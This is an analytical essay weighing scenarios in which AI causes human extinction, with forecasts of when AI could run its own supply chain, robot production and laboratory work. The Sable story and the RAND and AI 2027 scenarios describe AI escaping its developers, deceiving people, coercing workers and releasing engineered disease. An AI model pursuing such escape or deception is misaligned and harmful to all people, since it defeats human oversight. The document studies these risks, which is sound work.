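*AI 2027* is more cautious about its dates than many summaries of it are. Its writers consider their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, and they thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Even if the early software predictions came true, that would be little evidence of how fast anyone can build robot factories in 2029.

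Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a story about an AI named Sable. Sable escapes from the company that trained it, acquires money and computers, and gets people to do things for it without understanding why. It releases an engineered disease that causes cancer, but it doesn't try to kill everyone yet because it still needs people to run the power stations and factories. The survivors give it more computing power so that it can look for treatments, and they build robots to do the jobs of the dead. Sable later develops machinery so advanced that it no longer needs people, and they die as it uses up the planet.

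In Yudkowsky's earlier example, everyone died at once, soon after a little laboratory work. Sable first depends on people for a long time, which makes the story easier to reconcile with the survival requirement. Unlike in the RAND study, the disease serves to make people need AI and robots, so Sable can succeed even if most people live. But a catastrophe could just as easily disrupt the chip plants and supply chains Sable relies on, or lead frightened governments to shut AI down.

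### A map of failures

Sienicki and Sienicki chose not to write a story. Their October 2026 analysis breaks the route to disaster into links, each of which needs its own evidence:

hazardous AI activity → effects in the real world → spread on a large scale → failure to intervene → catastrophe for civilization → failure to survive or recover → existential outcome

They also answer the objection that AI has no body, arguing that a robotic body is one way to affect the world, alongside software, communication networks, organizations and people who act on an AI's advice. They cite experiments in which language models used online tools, but concede that these don't show that AI could reliably operate critical infrastructure. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks software is harmless, but it mostly concerns the early steps toward extinction, and the dispute is mostly about the final steps.

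One mechanism they discuss is a cascade, in which a power failure cuts off communications, the loss of communications delays repairs, and the delay prolongs the power failure. They point out that a single action could start a cascade that then continues without an active AI. A cascade could therefore outlast the AI that began it. But like any attack on infrastructure, it would do little harm to the most isolated people and would probably cut off the AI's own electricity.

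Their notation helps to locate the disagreement between RAND and the Observatory. Let *C* be a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and let *Q* be the chance that people avoid extinction if it happens. (Sienicki and Sienicki also define versions for the other existential outcomes.) Then

P(extinction) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(extinction without *C*)

Vermeer's team studied 1 − *Q* for three kinds of catastrophe and concluded that it is small for nuclear war but harder to dismiss for disease and the most powerful greenhouse gases. The Observatory worries that an AI could take over without a catastrophe on that scale and cause extinction afterwards, a possibility that the last term covers. We can't infer the size of that term from a small 1 − *Q*, so Vermeer's team could be right about nuclear war and the Observatory's concern could still be justified.

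*Q* can also mislead on its own. Suppose there is a 9 percent chance of a catastrophe that people survive and a 1 percent chance of one that kills everyone. *Q* is then 90 percent. If better safeguards cut the first chance to 1 percent and the second to half a percent, *Q* falls to about 67 percent, even though the chance of extinction has halved. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an intervention can make the remaining catastrophes look deadlier by preventing so many of the milder ones.

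### How long each AI needs people

The scenarios differ less in their weapons than in how they deal with the AI's dependence on human work.

| Scenario | Physical means | What people do for the AI | When the dependence ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, nuclear war | Existing warheads | Give it authority, or believe its deceptions | It doesn't; people survive |
| RAND, disease | Pathogens, then some way to reach isolated survivors | Laboratory work and delivery, unless robots do it | It must end as the maintainers die |
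| RAND, greenhouse gases | Chemical plants | Make the gases without knowing why | It may not need to end, since the gases persist |
| *AI 2027* | Robot factories, biological weapons, drones | Help build the robot economy and trust the AI | By 2030, before the killing |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Disease, robots, later more advanced machinery | Run infrastructure, do laboratory work, build robots | Gradually, before the last people die |
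| Sienicki and Sienicki | Any channel, including infrastructure and weapons | Grant access and act on its outputs | Not specified |

In both full scenarios, the AI stops needing people before the last person dies. The main exception is greenhouse gases, which kill slowly enough that people would have a long time to respond.

### The limits of scenario studies

A detailed scenario can show that an outcome is possible, but not how probable it is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance of happening. Readers often find a scenario more believable as it gains detail, although each added detail could turn out differently. One scenario being unlikely also doesn't make extinction unlikely, because thirty separate scenarios with a 1 percent chance each could add up to a large risk. Critch and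 Tsimerman describe their own scenarios as possibilities that people can work to avoid, which is about as much as the method can support.

Writers also tend to say least about the physical steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reduces sudden loss of control to three steps: a superintelligent AI exists, it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humans go extinct. Nearly everything the two sides disagree about is in the second step. According to the paper, work on this kind of risk includes relatively few concrete scenarios because researchers concentrate on preventing dangerous AI from being built or on aligning it first. That is a sensible priority for a developer, but it leaves open how hard the second step would be, which matters a great deal if prevention fails.

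Anyone who worked out exactly how to kill every human being would be wrong to publish it, and Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately avoid operational detail. Such omissions weaken the public evidence both for and against these scenarios, because outsiders, including sceptics, can't check whether a vague plan would work or has a flaw its author missed.

The scenarios also aren't independent of one another. The three-box model is based on someone else's fictional scenario, so it isn't additional evidence for the same sequence. Every writer also has to decide how people react. The communities in the RAND study isolate themselves as soon as they recognize the danger, while the public in *AI 2027* keeps trusting the machines until it is too late. Tabletop exercises can make such choices more realistic, but the players know that no lives are at stake.

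The survival requirement is easier to study safely. Engineers could keep people out of a data center, leave its robots to maintain it, and record how long it ran before something broke that the robots couldn't fix.

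## Estimates of how soon AI could run its own supply chain

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She defines this as AI systems, along with the mines, chip plants, power stations and robots that support them, that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots that kept a data center running for a year with spare parts from factories staffed by people would not qualify, because those factories would also have to run without people. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone early in 2036, the machines could probably keep growing for centuries.

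To meet this definition, the AIs would have to do more than survive. They would have to repair what they had, expand by mining quartz, making chips and putting up buildings, and cope with surprises such as geomagnetic storms or pollution from their own industry. Surviving AIs that ran on salvaged chips wouldn't meet the definition until they could make new ones, so an AI could conceivably outlive people by some years before it counted as self-sufficient.

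The forecast depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might know how to maintain a power station but have no robots there because people still do the work. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage of her definition. She expects chipmakers and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a twenty-year delay could agree with her about AI's abilities and still reject her date.

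### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In April, Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, divided the road to full automation into stages. She compares how much a sector produces with everyone at work, with all the people gone, and with all the AI gone. Call these three amounts *Y*, *Y*(no people) and *Y*(no AI). Her milestones are then:

- Adequacy: *Y*(no people) > 0
- Parity: *Y*(no people) > *Y*(no AI)
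- Supremacy: *Y*(no people) > *Y*

Farming is a long way from the first of these. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90 percent without tractors and other machinery, but they would fall by 100 percent without people, because no one would operate the machines. Chess has reached supremacy, since adding a human partner to a computer takes time and money without improving its play.

To survive without humans, AI would need adequacy in AI production. A chip plant running at a small fraction of its normal speed might be enough for an AI with a large stock of chips and no competitors. But a single essential job that no machine can do would keep output at zero. Adequacy could also go unnoticed, because a company whose machines could barely manage alone would have no reason to test them without staff.

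Cotra applies the scale to AI research as well as AI production. In April she expected adequacy in research within a couple of years, if it hadn't already happened, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, around 2031. She thinks the resulting AIs would need far less data to learn a new skill, so automating production would mostly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Bare adequacy in production is roughly what she means by self-sufficiency, so her January forecast implies better than even odds of it by early 2036.

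Events since then have supported the research half of this forecast. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative. In November, she concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI had probably already made Anthropic's progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI did much of the research. She based this on an investigation of the company by METR, where she works, though she took no part in the investigation.

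None of this is direct evidence about mines or chip plants. Cotra's *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) suggests that, among people who worry little about extinction, many now expect human-level AI soon but think it will change the physical world slowly. She proposes asking them to imagine that AI does all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress at the old pace each calendar year would then bring.

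### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee holds a position close to the one Cotra describes. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts there would be enough robot bodies for it to use. In his 2026 debate with Cotra, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

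Lee bases this mainly on years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship was using small wheeled robots to deliver lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profits have slowed their spread. Similarly, he says Waymo's driverless taxis work but will take years to replace most human drivers.

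Two examples from transport and delivery are limited evidence about chip plants, where a stoppage costs far more than a late delivery. But they do show that a robot can work and still be adopted slowly, whereas Cotra assumes in the forecast that adoption will be quick.

Some forecasts fall in between. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. On the same podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027, so the two disagree much more about software than about whether robots will be able to fold laundry.

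Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. When Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling each year, he said that growth and falling costs are quite predictable once they start. So a large part of their disagreement is about whether today's humanoid robots are an early version of such machines. If they are, the ten to twenty years have already begun.

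### Hands, minds and repairs

Cotra thinks humanoid robots do little useful work today mainly because their AI isn't good enough, as was the case with self-driving cars. Lee is more worried about their hands. He says a robot can learn to dance fairly easily because dancing is just physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a human hand feels. Others reply that robots can use other kinds of sensors, just as self-driving cars supplement cameras with lidar and radar.

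Some historical evidence supports Cotra's view. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have also used such machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples show that an intelligent operator can do a lot with a crude hand. But operators have mostly used remote control where nobody could go in person, which suggests that it was slow or expensive, and many people who use a hook also have a healthy hand.

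Engineers could test whether today's humanoid robots are limited by their hardware or by the AI controlling them. Experienced technicians would operate the robots from another room and try to repair pumps, chipmaking machines and power lines. If the technicians failed at a job they could easily do in person, the robot would need a better body or better senses. If they succeeded where AI had failed, the robot would need better AI.

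Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. The redesign would help an AI only if people did it while they were still alive, or if the robots could do it themselves.

Lee is at least as worried about durability. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee says that a robot whose elbow motor wore out every week wouldn't be economically viable. That is probably true for a company, but if no people were left, an AI would only need each robot to do more work than its repairs required.

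If a robot runs for 168 hours and then needs 24 hours of work from another robot, the fleet would spend a seventh of its working time on repairs, which is wasteful but sustainable. If each repair took 200 hours, the robots would break faster than they could repair one another. This calculation leaves out spare parts, which people or machines would also have to make.

Lee thinks robot hands made of steel and plastic may never match some of the human hand's abilities. He compares them to aircraft, which beat birds in several respects, though nobody knows how to build one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. Cotra finds the same comparison more worrying, because a very capable AI might skip robots and direct laboratory work on small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can confidently call this very unlikely. Lee agrees that enough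 clever AIs would probably find something that works, but thinks it could take decades.

This possibility makes Cotra's forecast harder to check. Slow progress in robotics would push back her date for the robot route, as she says, but it would be only weak evidence against the biological route.

### What chip workers know

Lee guesses that restarting the chip industry without its workers might take decades, assuming that their tacit knowledge would disappear with them, but Cotra describes two ways AI might acquire that knowledge. Companies could already have trained AI on the work because automating it was profitable. Or AI could have become so good at learning that it would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

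Lee wondered how strong the profit motive for automating chip plants would be, since the machines might not run any faster and replacing the workers might not save much more than their salaries. Cotra answered that the large profits would come from opening more plants, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, is preparing to make. Collier added that American plants already have trouble finding people with the right training. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable but suspected that the difficulty of passing on Taiwanese know-how might be what limits how many can open.

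If he is right, companies have a strong reason to capture that know-how. They could record what experienced technicians do and give the recordings to an AI that advises beginners at a new plant. This would make it easier to open plants in Arizona and would also remove one of the main reasons an AI has to keep the technicians alive.

Learning by trial and error would be much harder after everyone had died. A wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced chip plant, so an AI that had to see finished chips before making its next change would get about four attempts a year. Trying many settings on different wafers at once and measuring the wafers between steps would help a lot, but the AI's machines would be wearing out as it learned. Cotra's first reason is therefore the more important one for survival, because an AI that had learned the work beforehand could start with a plant that was still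 running.

### The last 1 percent of the job

Lee expects most automation to stop just short of completion. A machine bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it can do 95 or 99 percent of a job if a person brings it parts and fixes it when it breaks. Owners would hire that person and expand the operation. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks. She compares this to the path to language models. Programmers first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess, and broad training later produced systems that learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

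Cotra asked whether a few thousand people could fill the gaps in a mostly automated supply chain that used millions of robots. Lee didn't think so, because the work is too scattered.

Automating 99 percent of the work in the AI production stack might not remove 99 percent of the people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 million people support the stack at 100,000 sites, and robots take over 99 percent of every job. The remaining work would equal 200,000 full-time jobs. But if each site needs someone present day and night, it needs about five people to cover the shifts, so the 100,000 sites would need 500,000 people, most of them on standby. Better robots would reduce this number only slowly until whole sites could run without anyone.

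Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, and she wants somebody to track the number as it falls. She says the difference between a million and a thousand matters a great deal, because an AI that needed only thousands or hundreds of people might find enough who could be coerced or were willing to help.

An AI that depended on tens of millions of workers would have to keep much of the ordinary economy going to feed and supply them, and they would be spread across many countries under governments that can protect them. If it needed only a thousand, they could live in a few guarded compounds. If everyone else were dead, the AI would need only a little more automation to do without those thousand too.

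The skills these people need matter as well as their number. Cotra describes workers wearing head cameras and earpieces who do whatever the AI tells them. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people tolerated it. He would still expect it to take tens of millions of workers. An AI could replace a worker who refused if it had instructions for the job, but not if that worker was the only person able to fix a certain machine.

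### A fleet that doubles every year

The number of robots is easier to calculate than their abilities. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoids in the first year and double their output every year after that. After *n* years they will have built

10,000 × (2^*n* − 1)

This gives about 10.2 million after ten years. The total passes 100 million in the fourteenth year, which is within Lee's estimate of ten to twenty years for the same expansion.

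If every robot lasts exactly two years, only those from the last two years still work. In year ten that is

10,000 × (2^8 + 2^9) = 7.68 million

or three quarters of all the robots ever built. Short lives matter less than one might expect, because in a fleet that doubles every year most of the robots are new. But if robots lasted a week and nobody repaired them, only about 98,000 would be working at any one time in year ten.

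The robots' two-year lifespan would matter much more once the factories stopped. If people ran those factories and everyone died at the end of year ten, the fleet would shrink to 5.12 million robots within a year and to zero within two, unless the robots learned to repair one another or restarted production.

The real starting point is a little higher. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Starting from there instead of from 10,000 brings every later total forward by only about eight months, whereas the rate of growth can change the dates by as much as fifteen years:

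| Yearly output doubles every | 1 million built by | 10 million built by | 100 million built by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 12 months | 2030 | 2034 | 2037 |
| 24 months | 2034 | 2041 | 2047 |

Production of humanoid robots has recently doubled about every six months, but Denain and Rivière call this pace anomalous. Production started from very small numbers, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Production of four-legged robots, which already do inspection and security work, has doubled about every ten months. Production of robotic arms, a mature product, has taken about eight years to double.

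Manufacturers will keep doubling their output only if customers keep finding work for the robots, so the dispute about minds and hands matters here too. Denain and Rivière set it aside by assuming that robots suddenly become useful and demand soars at the end of 2027, then look for what would run out first. Most parts are plentiful except precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. The world's current output of these would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of them went into humanoids.

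If output doubles every year from 16,000, manufacturers would reach that ceiling around 2030. Suppliers should have raised it by then, since reducers are much easier to make than chips. Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Very dexterous hands would make these numbers harder to reach, because they could triple the number of reducers in each robot.

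New factories also take time to build. A Chinese company with unlimited money might finish one in six to nine months, but in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to staff them. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and workers throughout, and mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their figures are therefore conservative estimates of how fast a capable AI could expand production, but the robot industry they describe would stop if its workers died.

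About five million robots could in principle do the work of 20 million people, because a robot working around the clock at human speed would work more than four times the hours of a full-time employee. In the table's twelve-month row, that many robots would exist by 2033, which fits Cotra's forecast if today's humanoids need only better AI, not better bodies. If the necessary body first appears in 2040 and manufacturers have to start again at 10,000 a year, they would build the five-millionth robot in 2048. They could probably start at a higher rate, because they would already have factories for earlier models.

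### The industrial explosion

A constant doubling time is only a convenient assumption. Forethought's 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion* argues that growth would speed up as machines took over the work of making more machines. It divides the process into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. With better planning and instructions, the same people could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
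2. Robots replace the workers. Using roughly today's physical technology, robot factories could copy themselves about once a year.
3. Very small machines build things from individual molecules or atoms, and might eventually double in days or weeks.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same sequence, including the case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources would set.

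The third stage relies partly on experience curves. Across many industries, costs fall by a similar percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If the number of robots doubled quickly, production experience would therefore accumulate quickly, and each generation could take less time to build the next. The essay also compares future machines with living things, some of which copy themselves within hours or days.

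One reader of the Forethought essay objected to treating biology as an upper limit on speed, since vehicles can outrun cheetahs. The researcher David Manheim thought the estimate for the first stage might be too cautious. If the best workers are many times better than average, an AI that brought everyone up to their level would gain more than an estimate based on a normal distribution of ability would predict. He may be right about design and management, but in bricklaying and cable work, workers' strength and the weight of the materials leave less room for improvement, even with perfect instructions.

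A superintelligence might also learn more from each unit it built, but this could matter less than it seems. Suppose ordinary learning would cut the doubling time to a month once there were 100 billion robots, and a superintelligence could reach the same doubling time with 10 billion. It would save the time needed for a little over three doublings. After that one-time gain, learning would continue along the same curve as before.

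Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, checks the second stage with government data on what each American industry buys from the others. His method doesn't depend on guesses about future inventions. In an economy with only one product, the fastest possible growth rate would be

*g* = (1 − *a*) / *k* − *d*

where *a* is the share of output used up as materials, *k* is the amount of equipment needed to make one unit a year, and *d* is the share of equipment that wears out each year. If *a* is 0.5, *k* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, then *g* is 0.9, or 90 percent a year. Binder does the equivalent calculation for about 400 industries and adds the cost of robots and computing in place of wages. A longer account of the work, *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, gives a rate of 0.788 a year with factories running as hard as in a national emergency. Output would then double in about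 ten and a half months.

The United States grows far more slowly because it consumes around four fifths of what it makes and lacks the workers to staff many new factories at once. Robots would remove the labor limit. A $30,000 robot that replaced labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would lengthen to twenty months. Replacing fossil fuels would also lengthen it, to closer to two years at today's costs. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* estimates that production methods adapted to robots could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

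These speeds apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and machines, and getting there takes longer. Binder calculates that if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years, which is more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible three years after a surge in demand. The estimates may differ because Binder models the transition with only 71 broad sectors, so a shortage of one kind of gear could easily be hidden in a sector that covers all machinery.

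Advanced chips could cause a similar problem. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* thought it might be hard to double chip production every year with current technology, because the industry is complex and new equipment takes a long time to arrive. The reply was that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so heavy spending could make up for the delays, although a larger sector might contain a hidden bottleneck. Money can buy more lithography machines, but the purchasing data can't show how long it takes to learn to run them. Binder's calculation assumes that AGI can already run them, so it can't settle the argument about tacit knowledge.

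In reply to people who think some jobs will resist automation, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. This is a good argument about growth, but it assumes those workers are alive. An economy twenty times the size of today's would not be self-sufficient if it still needed people for one essential job in twenty. But it would leave behind far more robots, chips and solar panels than today's economy would, so an AI willing to gamble on rebuilding from salvage would have a much better chance of succeeding.

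## What tests and deployed machines show about robots and laboratories

Forecasts of self-sufficient AI differ partly over facts that people can check now, such as how often a robot finishes an unfamiliar job and how many workers a chip plant employs. Most of this evidence concerns the survival requirement. Companies build robots mainly to carry, fold, weld and drive, and few of them could reach a mountain village, let alone search it.

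### Unfamiliar rooms and unfamiliar robots

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues tested a general-purpose robot model that the American company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The model receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and produces the next short stretch of movement. A second model can help by drawing how the scene should look shortly afterwards, for example with the gripper closed around a fridge handle. The training data included good and failed attempts, labelled for speed and quality, so the testers could ask the robot for fast work without mistakes.

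π0.7 often succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on tasks from its training. It succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time on new tasks, or on old tasks with a robot that had never done them. The team admits that with such varied training data it is hard to be sure which tasks are really new.

The robot needed step-by-step instructions for longer jobs. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which takes up to five minutes, from a single instruction, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step. The team then used recordings of this coaching to train a planner to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well as it had with a person. An AI that understood a repair could therefore talk its own robots through it.

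The shirt-folding test is more useful for deciding whether robots are limited by their AI or their hardware, which Cotra and Lee disagreed about. Ten operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling various robots, folded shirts remotely with a pair of industrial arms. They succeeded 80.6 percent of the time, and π0.7 succeeded 80 percent of the time. Someone folding shirts by hand would hardly ever fail, so the arms and grippers seem to hold back people and AI about equally on this task, which supports Lee. But the operators had never folded shirts with these arms before, and they would probably have improved with practice.

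Another 2026 trial supports Cotra. The California company Figure had its humanoid robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. If both models used the same robot bodies, better training alone made the robots about six times as successful. Figure chose the tasks and ran the trial itself, so the comparison between the two models is more informative than the 56 percent success rate.

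A success rate of 56 percent sounds hopeless for an AI with nobody to help it, but a robot can often try again. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that it ruins something permanently. If the robot keeps trying until one or the other happens, its chance of finishing the job is

*p* / (*p* + *d*)

If each attempt has a 56 percent chance of success (*p*) and a 1 percent chance of ruining something (*d*), a robot that keeps retrying would finish about 98 percent of its jobs. But it would have only a 17 percent chance of getting through a hundred jobs without ruining anything. Household trials measure *p* and reveal little about *d*, which matters more for survival. Dropping a towel does no harm, but a server might never work again after a fall.

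### How long robots run alone

Trials of flexible robots cover very little of the 8,760 hours in a year. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that let its robots do tasks longer than ten minutes. A few months earlier, the company had reported that one of its robots made espresso drinks for thirteen hours. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a longer deployment, but people corrected the robots when necessary, and the developers used those corrections as training data. Technicians also maintained and repaired the robots used by Ai and colleagues.

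Less flexible machines have run unattended for much longer. For more than twenty years, the Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run parts of its factories with nobody present for up to a month at a time, while robots make parts for more robots. Those machines repeat a few jobs in a building designed around them, and people return to restock materials and make repairs. An AI that outlived people would need robots that could run at least as long and also work in unfamiliar places.

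### The sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks describes folding towels as one of the easier tests of dexterity. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who notes that a simple pinch is enough, a camera can show whether the grip has worked, and an error of a centimetre or more doesn't matter. So the trials by Figure and Physical Intelligence don't refute Brooks, because he is thinking of jobs that require a sense of touch.

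Brooks's argument starts from how much people sense through their hands. A hand has about 17,000 sensitive pressure receptors, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and muscles and tendons also sense forces. Machine learning has succeeded with speech, images and text, where engineers already knew how to record the signal and keep the parts that people need. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades working out how far they could compress a voice and still have the listener understand it. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store or play back touch, so a robot that learns from videos of people's hands misses much of the information those people were using. Brooks expects that nobody will profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity for more than ten years. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

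Past successes are weak evidence that robots need a sense of touch. Engineers prepared the data carefully in three successful cases, but a fourth might work differently, perhaps with wrist cameras instead of touch sensors in the fingertips.

Brooks also describes a demonstration from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With numb fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long. He presents this as evidence that robots will need touch. But the woman still lit the match when she could feel forces only in the rest of her hand and arm. A factory owner could hardly accept a worker who took four times as long on every task, but an AI with no competitors and robots that could work day and night might accept it for most repairs. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that clumsy robots will sell slowly than that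 they couldn't keep an AI running.

Holson had proposed a "humanoid robot Olympics" of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Brooks cited them in September 2025 as examples of what robots could not yet do. By December, Physical Intelligence had solved a series of these tasks by fine-tuning its latest model, which means training it further on each task. Crude grippers can therefore do more than Brooks's essay might lead a reader to expect. But fine-tuning requires somebody to supply examples of each new task, and a robot in an abandoned power station would have no one to demonstrate a repair.

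### Mistakes in seeing

A robot with little sense of touch in its hands has to rely on its cameras, and AI models still misread pictures that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models with 2,876 short questions on skills such as reading text, counting and following moving objects, and found consistent weaknesses.

*StateSight* (2026) asks models to work out a spatial arrangement from a picture. Their most common type of mistake was misreading the picture, ahead of faulty reasoning. *StateSight* also gave the tasks to thirty adults, so it can distinguish questions that are hard only for models from those that are also hard for people.

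For survival, it matters whether a robot's mistakes are random or always the same. A maintenance robot might read the same gauge every hour for a year. If it misread one time in fifty at random, it could take three readings and go with the majority, which would be wrong about one time in 850. If it always misread the gauge because of a reflection on the glass, more readings from the same spot wouldn't help, but it could move its camera. These tests probably exaggerate the problem a little, because they ask models about a fixed picture.

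Poor machine vision would also make it harder for robots to reach everyone. Drones looking for the last survivors would have to tell hidden people from rocks and animals in every forest on Earth.

### A laboratory full of beginners

An AI could use human hands and eyes as long as people were alive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI advice helps people with almost no laboratory experience. This matters for the reach requirement because biology is the most plausible way for an AI to kill very large numbers of people without robots.

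The researchers divided 153 beginners at random into two groups and gave both 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory near Boston in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

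The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

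The trial was also too small for an outcome this rare. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Fewer did, which left only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The results make a very large benefit for beginners unlikely, but a moderate one remains quite possible.

Some of the details bear on tacit knowledge, which Lee thinks would be very hard to recover in chip plants. Both groups supported his view by rating YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show what the hands should do. But more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive and growing, which experts had expected beginners to find difficult without a mentor. At least some know-how that people usually teach in person is easier to pick up than its practitioners believe.

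An AI that hired people for its own purposes could choose experienced technicians, watch them through cameras and correct each mistake. In the trial, people decided for themselves when to ask for help, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But the researchers also made the work easier by supplying the building and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks.

Models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an OpenAI model from June 2026 beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four biology knowledge benchmarks and did very well at computer tasks such as running protein design software. These results are a reason to repeat the trial but can't replace it, because the 2025 models also had excellent benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an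 estimate of the worst that the best available AI could do.

### Who does the experiments

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialized biology models then filled in the sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported a 19 percent success rate, though for different targets.

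OpenAI carried out the laboratory tests with a protein company called Onava, so the model did none of the physical work. Even so, good designs reduce the amount of laboratory work needed. If each design has an 11 percent chance of working, independently of the others, testing 26 gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works. In a second round, the model changed parts of existing antibodies, which is easier than starting from nothing, and about two thirds of the new versions still attached. At that rate, three tests would give about the same chance of success.

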